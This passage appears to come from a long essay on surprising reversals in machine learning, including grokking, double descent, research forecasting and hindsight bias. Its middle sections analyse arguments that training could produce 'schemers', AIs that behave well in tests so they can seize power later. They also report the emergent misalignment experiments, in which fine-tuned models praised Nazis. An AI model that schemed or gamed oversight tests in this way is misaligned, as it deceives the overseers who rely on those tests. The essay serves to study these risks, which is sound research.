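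They do disagree about the role of weight size. Theorems by Boursier and Xu and their colleagues show that shrinking weights can cause the late improvement, but experiments by Kumar and Prieto and their colleagues show that they are not always the cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. Tian points out that a network that does not grok may have learned good features at once, never left the lazy phase, or settled on features that do not generalise.

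### Evidence from language models

Much less is known about grokking in large language models. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ang Lv and others as a sign that grokking also occurs in language tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for ways to monitor the change from memorising to generalising without a test set.

Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother curves in such models. Modular addition has an efficient solution that the network learns slowly and an inefficient one that it learns quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which it probably learns at different speeds. A sudden improvement in one skill could therefore go unnoticed in the average loss.

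*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the hope that much longer training could make up for the growing shortage of high-quality text. The results on small tasks make this conceivable, but in those experiments the delay before generalisation grew rapidly as the data shrank, and below a certain amount of data the network did not generalise at all.

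## 2019 to 2026: The failed prediction of overfitting in arguments about deceptive AI

Double descent and grokking both involve networks that can fit their training data perfectly in more than one way. AI safety researchers were immediately interested in double descent, because good behaviour in training may likewise be compatible with more than one goal. One of them used double descent to argue that deceptive AI is a serious possibility. Others later used the failed prediction of overfitting to attack the main argument for expecting deception.

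### Hubinger's reading of double descent

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the connection in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), published the same day as the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. Like them, he attributed the second descent to the implicit bias of training, which can select among many exact fits only beyond the interpolation threshold. He took the low test error of large networks as strong evidence that modern machine learning depends on a built-in bias toward solutions that are simple and quick to compute.

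Hubinger's next step was more speculative. A program that searches for ways to reach a goal can be shorter than the list of rules it replaces, so a preference for simplicity might favour such programs. It might also give them a simple stand-in for the goal the developers intended. Hubinger thought it could also favour *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves as its developers want during training because doing so serves some other goal.

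In a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger argued against a claim he had sometimes heard, that the biases of training become negligible as models and datasets grow. In Bayesian statistics, enough data outweighs the prior, but past the threshold every candidate model already fits the data, so any further gain from a larger model has to come from the bias. He concluded that, on a fixed dataset, larger models with zero training error are in some sense simpler than smaller ones.

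Commenters raised good objections to that post. Rohin Shah doubted that double descent happens in most realistic settings, and expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their data. John Maxwell pointed out that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave is short to describe but not smooth, and nobody had shown which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours. Goal-seeking programs and the solutions found by training could also both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but no animal is both.

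The exact results for minimum-norm regression support Hubinger's first step, because the implicit bias there determines whether an exact fit is harmless or terrible. But that bias is towards small weights, which has no obvious connection with planning or deception. Double descent is good evidence that the bias of training matters, but hardly any evidence about which goals it favours.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

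In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deception is the default outcome. Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful statement of the reasoning in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The paper defines a *schemer* as an AI that understands its training process and performs well in it in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the period over which training pressures the system to get results. A system could score highly without scheming if it valued coins in that episode, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer might value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. It would still collect the coins, for example to keep training from changing its goal.

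The counting argument has four steps:

1. Systems that score highly without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of long-term goals and still score highly, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems of other kinds.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

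The condition in the second step may not hold. Carlsmith notes that training might keep changing a system's goals no matter how well the system performs, in which case scheming would not protect them. The third step also needs a way to measure sets of goals, because the number of possible goals seems to be infinite.

Carlsmith hesitates over the move from the third step to the fourth. Bob may eat Mexican food tonight even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, because he may like it better. Training could likewise favour one class of system as a whole, even if that class has few members. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid them. He calls this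 version unprincipled but says it still moves him. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system somewhat above human level that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

He also explains how a large count can mislead. People build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps.

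Schemers and non-schemers both score highly in training, so those steps help only if something else in training works against schemers. Carlsmith's best candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. If a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and it takes ten of them to conclude that it should play along, scheming uses 0.1 per cent of its sequential computation. However, a schemer might need fewer parameters because its goal is simpler. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, so this difference is tiny. He guesses that the extra reasoning counts against schemers more than the simpler goal favours them, though he warns that it is unclear how far this toy calculation applies to real systems.

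### The same argument applied to overfitting

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that an argument of the same form would predict that training produces networks that overfit. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but it can do almost anything on new inputs if it overfits, so more networks overfit than generalise. Since large networks often generalise well, something must be wrong with the form of the argument.

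Belrose and Pope's example was a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 pairs, and the number of functions that agree with all of them has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets half of the remaining sums right, but the trained network generalised. They concluded that counting arguments provide no evidence for scheming.

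A smaller example shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose each input is a set of four on–off switches, and the correct answer is yes whenever switch 1 is on. There are 16 possible inputs and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, functions that assign yes or no to each. After training on eight of the inputs, 256 functions still fit. Only one of these is right on all eight remaining inputs. On average, they are right on half, so if training picked one at random, it would do no better than a coin toss on new inputs.

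Now suppose that training favours simple rules. Half of the total weight is split equally among the ten simplest functions, which are "always yes", "always no", and the eight that depend on a single switch. The other half is split equally among all 65,536 functions. The correct function then starts with about 5 per cent of the weight, and the 255 wrong ones that fit the examples start with about 0.2 per cent between them, as long as none of the other simple functions fits. After training, the correct function has 96 per cent of the weight, even though 255 wrong functions still fit the examples.

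This objection refutes the strict version of the counting argument, in which training is likely to produce a schemer simply because schemers are more numerous. It does not refute the hazy version, because Carlsmith already allowed that training may favour one class over another. It also does not show that training favours the intended goal, because the same calculation with other weights would favour a wrong function just as strongly.

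### Counting parameter settings instead

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said he had never argued that way. He said he had been counting parameter settings, or weighting each possibility by the length of the shortest program for it, much as the compression bounds do.

Whether one counts settings or functions makes a large difference even in a tiny network. A single threshold unit with two on–off inputs, weights of −1, 0 or 1, and a threshold of −0.5 or 0.5 has 18 possible settings, and there are 16 possible functions of its inputs. Four settings produce "always no" and four produce "always yes". Ten other functions get one setting each, and the last four, including exclusive-or, get none. Counting settings therefore gives more weight to the simplest functions, while counting functions weights all 16 equally.

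The experiments with randomly drawn parameters that Wilson cites suggest that counting parameter settings may give the right answer about overfitting. If so, the failed prediction of overfitting discredits arguments that count functions, but leaves open what counting parameter settings would imply about scheming.

Hubinger's argument may not always have been of this kind. When an audience member at his 2022 talk asked what he meant by the space of models, he said he usually meant either the weights or the functions they compute, and that the two were "pretty close". More importantly, nobody has carried out the better count, which would require knowing how much of a future system's parameter space leads to scheming. In 2019, Hubinger wrote that "we still don't really understand the inductive biases of our models".

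*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point at random along a radius and draw the chord at right angles through it, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to choose the chord. In the same way, a count of goals depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and training need not follow any of those divisions.

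The post still treats such counts as weak evidence, which puts it between Carlsmith and his critics. A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space one might choose, unless the space is defined to favor them. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution has no trouble producing legs. The commenter thought that the count sets a starting point, and that nearly all the work is finding out how the details of training change it. On that view, the two sides disagree more about how much training changes the odds than about logic.

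### Why testing settles one question and not the other

Another reply to Belrose and Pope is that networks do generalise, but tests reveal overfitting more easily than scheming. Overfitting shows up as test error, so researchers could see that the forecast was wrong by trying a network on new examples. They have also spent decades keeping the methods that did well on such tests. A schemer would do well on them too. Carlsmith worries that schemers pretend to be aligned on the tests meant to reveal their motives.

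In the four-switch example, suppose switch 4 is on only when a system has a real opportunity to seize power, and the eight training examples are all the inputs with switch 4 off. Again, 256 functions fit the examples, and they differ only when switch 4 is on. All of them pass every test with switch 4 off, so a perfect score on those tests doesn't rule out any of them.

This makes scheming harder to rule out but no more likely. With the earlier weights, the correct function still ends up with 96 per cent, even though switch 4 never varied in training. The result would change if training also favoured the function "follow switch 1, unless switch 4 is on". The two sides disagree about whether the corresponding policy is simple for a large network to learn.

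Developers can try to get around the problem with fake opportunities. Carlsmith thinks frequent and convincing traps would also force a schemer to use more computation to tell real opportunities from fake ones, which might make training less likely to produce schemers. But this works only if the system cannot easily recognise the traps.

### Evidence on how goals form

*A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* notes that established alignment researchers differ widely in how much deception concerns them. The most relevant experimental evidence since then is indirect. For small arithmetic tasks, theorists can now sometimes calculate which solution training will favour, as Tian did in 2025 for the features that appear during grokking, but nobody can do this for the goals of a large language model.

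Experiments published in 2025 showed that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Both sides can cite this result. It is further evidence against simple counting arguments, because a function picked at random from all those that fit the training examples would produce gibberish on other inputs, not consistent malice. But it also shows that the solution training favours can extend far beyond the examples in a direction the researchers did not intend. The models misbehaved openly, so the experiments do not show that training produces systems that hide their goals until they can gain power.

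The answer may also depend on what developers train systems to do. Carlsmith expects commercial incentives to lead developers to train AI systems for long-term goals. He considers scheming more plausible if they do, because such training would directly supply the kind of goal a schemer needs. This argument does not depend on counting. He suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

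## 2023 to 2026: How well researchers predict experiments in advance

The reversals described so far became famous because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong. Measuring that requires predictions recorded before the forecaster learns the result, on questions not chosen for being surprising. Several studies since 2025 have collected such predictions, a few from people and most from language models.

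### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took their questions from conference papers. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and lists the benchmarks on which a paper compared them. The forecaster must name the method that won on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and kept the results out of the descriptions.

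The human test used 45 pairs from five areas of language research, including reasoning, alignment and efficient models, with five researchers for each area. The 25 experts had written an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68 per cent had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, where coin tosses would average 50 per cent. Taking only the most accurate expert in each area raises the score to 60.0 per cent, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts by their scores on the same pairs. We calculate that with nine pairs per area, the best of five people tossing coins would average 69 per cent, so the higher score is not evidence of skill.

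The experts did not share a strong intuition either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would match it 69 per cent of the time. That figure is above 50 per cent because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts were also often misled by mathematical complexity, choosing the more mathematical method in pairs where it had lost. With only 45 pairs, a group whose true accuracy was anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent could plausibly have got this result, so it rules out high accuracy but not modest skill.

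Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 further, or *fine-tuned* it, on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4 per cent) and on 77 per cent of the full test set of 1,585. It had to give the same answer whichever method was presented first, a stricter rule than the experts faced.

A model can also score well through *leakage*, if its training data already contained the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure every test pair included a method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, in June 2024, and limited the search to earlier papers. Their cleanest test used unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The model had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. It was right on 21 of 33, or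 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own. Wen and colleagues also don't report the score for always choosing the baseline, which would be high if most new ideas failed.

### Old leaderboards and new ones

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods on a benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and compared it with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

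| Test pairs | Number | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, same years as the training pairs | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, 2024 onwards | 705 | 45.7% | 46.0% |
| Other fields, 2025 only | 52 | 53.9% | 48.1% |

The first row is the least protected against leakage. Many of its results had been public for years, and nobody outside Qwen3's developer knows when the model's training data ends. Mule and colleagues reply that, to benefit from leakage, a model would have to remember how two specific methods ranked on a specific leaderboard, and that Qwen3 did poorly before fine-tuning. Both points are reasonable, but the small model's advantage over GPT-5 disappears in the second row. The change of field and the smaller differences between paired methods in the newer set may each explain some of that drop. Another version of the small model, which writes out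 its reasoning, was right on 57.7 per cent of the 52 pairs from 2025.

The scoring makes the lower figures hard to interpret. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a model had to be right in both orders. Guessing afresh each time would score 25 per cent, while guessing once and keeping the same choice would score 50. A score of 46 per cent could therefore come from a model with no skill or from a skilled but somewhat inconsistent one.

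Always choosing the newer method would also do well on the first row. We calculate from Mule and colleagues' counts that the newer method won 72 per cent of the pairs whose publication years differed. The descriptions gave no dates, but a model can often infer which method is newer. The fine-tuned model was right on 85 per cent of the pairs that the newer method won and 70 per cent of those that the older one won, so it relied on more than age.

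### Forecasts of experiments that nobody had run

Three studies from October 2026 used new experiments instead of published results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started from middling solutions to eight past Kaggle competitions, which are public contests to build the best model for a given task. Language models proposed and carried out 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models predicted each new score after seeing the code and the proposed change.

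The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of 82 per cent of the changes, and the weakest, Kimi K3, 69 per cent. Predicting the size of the changes was harder. The squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, which would be 1 for a perfect forecaster, was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. All five models underestimated large effects. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on a dog-breed classifier's starting weights ten times as strong, as a plausible change that would do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in the score, but the score improved by one standard deviation.

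Nobody had tested these exact changes before, but the competitions are old, and the models' training data may include accounts of what worked in them. That could help explain why Opus 5.5's squared correlation was 0.94 on one task and 0.39 on another. Bansal and colleagues also tested each change only once, so some of the apparent prediction errors may be due to noise in the outcomes.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reduced the risk of leakage. AI agents read seven papers released in August and September 2026 and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Before any of these ran, the agents set a threshold for each result and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. Their forecasts were more accurate than a base rate but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals, so the agents' own reading and searching added little.

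Kanke's study also shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the wording of the question. Four sets of proposals tested whether a model's own errors disrupt its later output more than random errors do. Reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea, but only three passed. Those three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth had set it at 8.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 24 human experts and 20 models could work on unpublished research problems by choosing one experiment after another and learning from each result. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Someone who predicts single experiments badly may still do well at this task by choosing informative experiments and changing their approach quickly.

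### Emergent misalignment and the survey that preceded it

One of the best-documented surprises of the period was a change in model behaviour called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers wanted to know whether the model could describe its own habits. When they asked it to rate its alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tried harmless questions on other subjects. Some of the answers praised Nazis or recommended enslaving humanity. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o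 almost never did.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes two controls. The effect disappeared when the code had no flaws, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for flawed code, for example to use in a computer security class. It therefore mattered that the answers deceived the user, not just that the code was flawed.

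Before publishing, Evans's team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes Evans's account of the method. The researchers read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The mix kept the list from giving away the answer, as a direct question about insecure code might have.

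After publication, some people said they had expected the result. Such claims are prone to hindsight bias, so the survey is better evidence of what people expected. One commentator, Colin Fraser, reported having predicted earlier that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. This was correct, but too vague to predict this particular result.

The survey, which Evans calls "little", asked for degrees of surprise instead of probabilities, so nobody can score it like the other forecasts. The team also ran it because the result had surprised them, so it has the same selection problem as the historical cases. It shows that one result was unexpected, but not how often researchers are wrong.

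Evans knows of no theory that predicted the effect. His partial explanation is that an assistant that is malicious only when writing code would be a very odd character, whereas text written by people contains many characters who are bad in general. Training might therefore make a model malicious in general more easily than malicious only in code. This resembles the implicit bias that selects among solutions that fit the training data exactly, except that this preference comes from what the model learned earlier.

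Later work narrowed the finding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a 2026 replication, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it with little loss of performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but mainly because they differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially with the choice of judge and threshold, and that it can count a general loss of ability as misalignment. The original result still refutes the expectation that narrow training has only narrow effects, but it doesn't show that broad effects are typical.

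Knowing about the phenomenon has not made individual cases easy to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasters could predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception. One measure was the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, although the original finding had been public for more than a year. A forecaster trained on earlier outcomes reached 0.80. Leakage is unlikely to explain that score, because the researchers produced the outcomes themselves and tested the forecaster on models and datasets it had not trained on. But they measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions,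 which may not reflect how a model acts in open conversation.

### Similar methods and general rules

A general belief about a technique can be true and useful yet barely help to predict individual comparisons, so the experts' 48.9 per cent doesn't show that their general beliefs are no better than a coin toss. Suppose an expert correctly believes that a technique improves accuracy by one percentage point on average. In any single comparison, details such as the dataset and the step size also shift the difference, with a standard deviation of three points. An expert who always backs the technique will then be right only 63 per cent of the time, but the average of 100 such comparisons would favour the technique with a probability above 99.9 per cent.

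Someone who accurately predicts which of two methods will perform better could still hold wrong general beliefs about learning algorithms. Published comparisons mostly involve methods and model sizes that researchers already use, so few of them would test, for example, the belief that networks far beyond the interpolation threshold must fail. The major reversals came when researchers tried conditions that others had avoided, such as random labels or training for a million steps.

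To estimate how reliable experts' general beliefs are, researchers would need a list of beliefs that weren't chosen for being doubtful, experts' probabilities for each, and an experiment to test each one. None of these studies did this. Van Hasselt and colleagues came somewhat closer with their six hypotheses about deep Q-networks, but they chose the hypotheses themselves, and six are too few to give a reliable rate.

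## Which habits of reasoning would have anticipated the reversals

Many of the reversals look avoidable, partly because clues to them were published years earlier and partly because we now know how things turned out. A habit of reasoning deserves credit for anticipating a reversal only if people could have used it with the tools of their day and it would not also have cast doubt on many true beliefs.

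False alarms are easy to overlook because a history of reversals includes only the beliefs that proved false. Suppose a field holds 100 confident beliefs, of which ten are false, and a suspicious researcher doubts eight of the false ones but also 45 of the 90 true ones. Judged by that history, the researcher would have been right eight times out of ten. Yet only 8 of the researcher's 53 doubts were justified, or 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for doubting beliefs at random.

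Any habit we extract from the reversals will fit them well, just as a model looks good on the test points used to choose it. We can partly correct for this by looking for cases where the habit would have given the wrong answer.

### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, with a different outcome for each group.

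Students who saw only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those also told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Across six versions of the experiment, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds increased.

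In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their answers by an average of 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Neither increase was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

The students also rated the importance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who knew no outcome gave 4.28 to the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. A clue can therefore look important because of what followed. The 2018 table in which final sharpness was close to 2/α may have looked like a minor detail to most readers at the time.

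Fischhoff argued that this makes it harder to learn from the past. People who underestimate how surprising an event was see little reason to change the rules they were using when they failed to predict it.

The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. The replication database FORRT, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper and one successful one, which had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Its entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of a related 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results. That replication succeeded, with 608 participants and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

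A common remedy for hindsight bias is to *consider the opposite* by giving reasons why something else could have happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a study in which physicians who gave a reason for each candidate diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though still some. But the remedy can backfire. In *When debiasing backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant bias, but listing ten increased it. People apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way.

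Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise protects people only where feedback is clear and frequent, as in chess or weather forecasting. Machine learning researchers get quick feedback on the experiments they run, but none on those they skip as pointless.

### Seven habits and where they fail

| Habit | Would have cast doubt on the belief that | Who used it at the time | Would have misled about |
|---|---|---|---|
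| Ask which models and problems a theorem covers | adding layers to perceptrons is sterile | Block, 1970 | TD-Gammon, deep Q-networks |
| Do not read a weak upper bound as a forecast | boosting must eventually overfit | Freund and Schapire, 1997 | tasks on which error did follow the bound |
| Keep representation, training and generalisation apart | a network able to fit anything will predict badly | Minsky, on perceptrons | the effect of training on generalisation |
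| Solve the smallest case exactly | an approximator can safely replace a table of values | Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996 | how networks scale, and the largest usable step size |
| Extend the axis past the usual stopping point | training is useless once test error has stalled | Schapire and colleagues, 1998, with boosting | boosting with wrong labels |
| Collect known exceptions to a rule | more weights than examples means overfitting | Breiman, 1995 | margins in boosting |
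| Run the control that could break the favoured explanation | limited capacity explains good generalisation | Zhang and colleagues, 2016 | whether small networks can learn alone |

### Theorems, proofs and bounds

Block needed no new mathematics in 1970 to point out that Minsky and Papert had analysed only the simplest perceptron. But Minsky and Papert knew the limits of their theorems well, and they still judged deeper machines to be sterile. Checking what a theorem covers shows which forecasts need other support.

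The habit can also make people too cautious. If Tesauro had treated the gaps in the convergence proofs as a reason to stop, he would not have built TD-Gammon. The same caution would have ruled out deep Q-networks.

Sometimes the gap is inside the proof. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied such gaps in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), mainly through Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that

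corners − edges + faces = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's well-known proof that polyhedra always give 2 begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. Cauchy took for granted that this step always works, but it fails for a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped cavity inside. That solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Its surface is in two separate pieces, so removing a face from one leaves the other closed, and a closed surface cannot be stretched flat.

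Lakatos described several ways to respond to such a counterexample. One, which he called *monster-barring*, is to declare that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. He preferred to find the step in the proof that fails and add it to the theorem as a condition. Reddi and colleagues did much the same for Adam when they found the false assumption about step sizes and changed the algorithm so that the assumption held. Their own proof also had a flaw, so one such repair may not be enough.

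A reader with pen and paper could have found the error in Adam's convergence proof as soon as the proof appeared in 2014. But anyone who refused to use Adam because of that error would have given up a method that trains networks well.

A weak upper bound on error is not a reliable forecast, because the actual error may be much lower. Freund and Schapire warned against taking their own bound for boosting too literally. But people who dismiss every loose bound will miss some good warnings. The classical bound was roughly right in some of Cohn and Tesauro's experiments, and a polynomial with as many parameters as noisy data points predicts about as badly as classical theory suggests. A researcher who ignores the bound has no forecast, and so has to measure the error.

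### Separate questions and small cases

Minsky accepted Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, which was about training, and then asked separately which functions a perceptron could represent. The same distinction between training and representation would have helped in the 1990s, when many people concluded that a network would predict badly because it could fit any labels.

Distinguishing between representation, optimisation and generalisation becomes misleading when people treat them as independent. Making a network wider lets it represent more functions, tends to remove bad local minima and often lowers test error. Theorists who studied generalisation as a property of the model class alone spent years tightening bounds on that class, but much of generalisation depends on which solution training selects among the many that fit the data exactly.

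Solving tiny cases exactly has the best record of refuting the belief that a method always works. The two-state example of divergence in reinforcement learning needed only a few lines of algebra, yet it appeared eight years after temporal-difference learning was introduced. Simon and colleagues compare such solvable models to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator in physics, which give intuition about systems too complicated to solve.

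A small case can also lack a feature that matters. The step-size limit is exact for a quadratic bowl but led to wrong predictions for neural networks, because a bowl's curvature never changes. Another loss with just two parameters does reproduce the networks' behaviour, but a researcher in the 1990s had no obvious reason to choose it over the simpler bowl. Likewise, someone reasoning from the two-state example would wrongly expect deep Q-networks to diverge without limit.

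Papert's forecast that networks would scale very badly is the clearest example of an expert misled by a small case. In his 1988 essay, he relied partly on how slowly a tiny network had learned exclusive-or. But the network may have learned slowly partly because it was so small, since Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already reported that a few extra connections helped.

Papert had good reason to say that toy problems could not show that networks would scale, but it did not follow that toy problems showed networks would not scale. In the same essay, he defended the Wright brothers against critics who said that a short flight on a beach proved nothing about useful air transport.

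### Beyond the usual range

Researchers discovered boosting, double descent and grokking by continuing experiments past the point where others had stopped. Such experiments were often feasible much earlier. Vallet and others had measured the error of linear classifiers on both sides of the interpolation threshold by 1989. Papert remarked that the famous network demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970.

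But a researcher rarely knows how long to keep training. Someone who trained the first grokking network for a hundred times as long as it took to memorise its examples would still have had what looked like strong evidence that more training was useless. The full run used about as much compute as a thousand runs that end at memorisation, and many stalled networks never recover. More rounds of boosting can even make predictions worse when some of the data is wrongly labelled.

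Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, has written a series of essays on how far one can trust trends. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he argues that predicting by extrapolation alone defeats itself. He lists four breaks with the past:

- cheap storage, which made learning from large datasets practical around 1995
- enough computing power to train deep networks, around 2015
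- language models that pick up a task from a few examples in their input, in 2020
- grokking, in 2021.

The gaps between these breaks are getting shorter, so anyone who extrapolates consistently should expect trends to fail more often. Steinhardt admits that selection and the prominence of recent events probably shaped the list. A commenter objected that the list shows only that such breaks are hard to predict, and is no evidence that philosophical argument predicts them better. Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths, and that researchers who rely almost entirely on data should move closer to an even mix of the two.

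His next essay, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), proposes also using thought experiments to make forecasts. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gives evidence from current machine learning a weight of 4, comparison with other complex systems 3, and thought experiments 2. He considers it indefensible to weight either current systems or thought experiments five times as heavily as the other. He also gives a rule that could be scored against later results. If one of the three sources suggests a hypothesis and an hour's thought does not strongly rule it out, he gives at least a 30 per cent chance that the other two will eventually support it.

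The historical cases support using both methods, but giving each a fixed weight seems less useful than asking what a particular thought experiment leaves unspecified. Radford Neal specified his infinitely wide network precisely enough to calculate the effect of extra units, decades before most of the field accepted the answer. The argument that schemers outnumber other systems doesn't specify how likely training is to produce each kind, which is the decisive quantity, so it can support almost any conclusion.

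On the question Papert raised, people who extrapolated that larger networks would keep working made a more accurate forecast than he did from theory. But extrapolation is weakest when a model or training run enters a range that nobody has measured, such as past an interpolation threshold.

### Exceptions and controls

By 1998 a reader could have compiled a long list of exceptions to the rule that a model with more parameters than data must overfit, including Vallet's curves, MacKay's remark about common Bayesian practice, Bartlett's bound based on the size of the weights, and boosted trees with two million nodes. Breiman had asked theorists in 1995 why heavily parameterized neural networks don't overfit. Collecting such exceptions required only reading, and it perhaps had the best chance of anticipating a major reversal by many years.

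Monster-barring, the habit of dismissing counterexamples as special cases, usually kept researchers from anticipating the reversals. Geman and colleagues measured variance falling as their networks grew, but they blamed convergence problems and kept their general claim that variance rises with network size. Pattern recognition researchers could treat the peak in test error as a defect of plain least squares. Such explanations are often right, since most odd results come from mistakes or special circumstances, and a researcher who investigated every one would get little else done.

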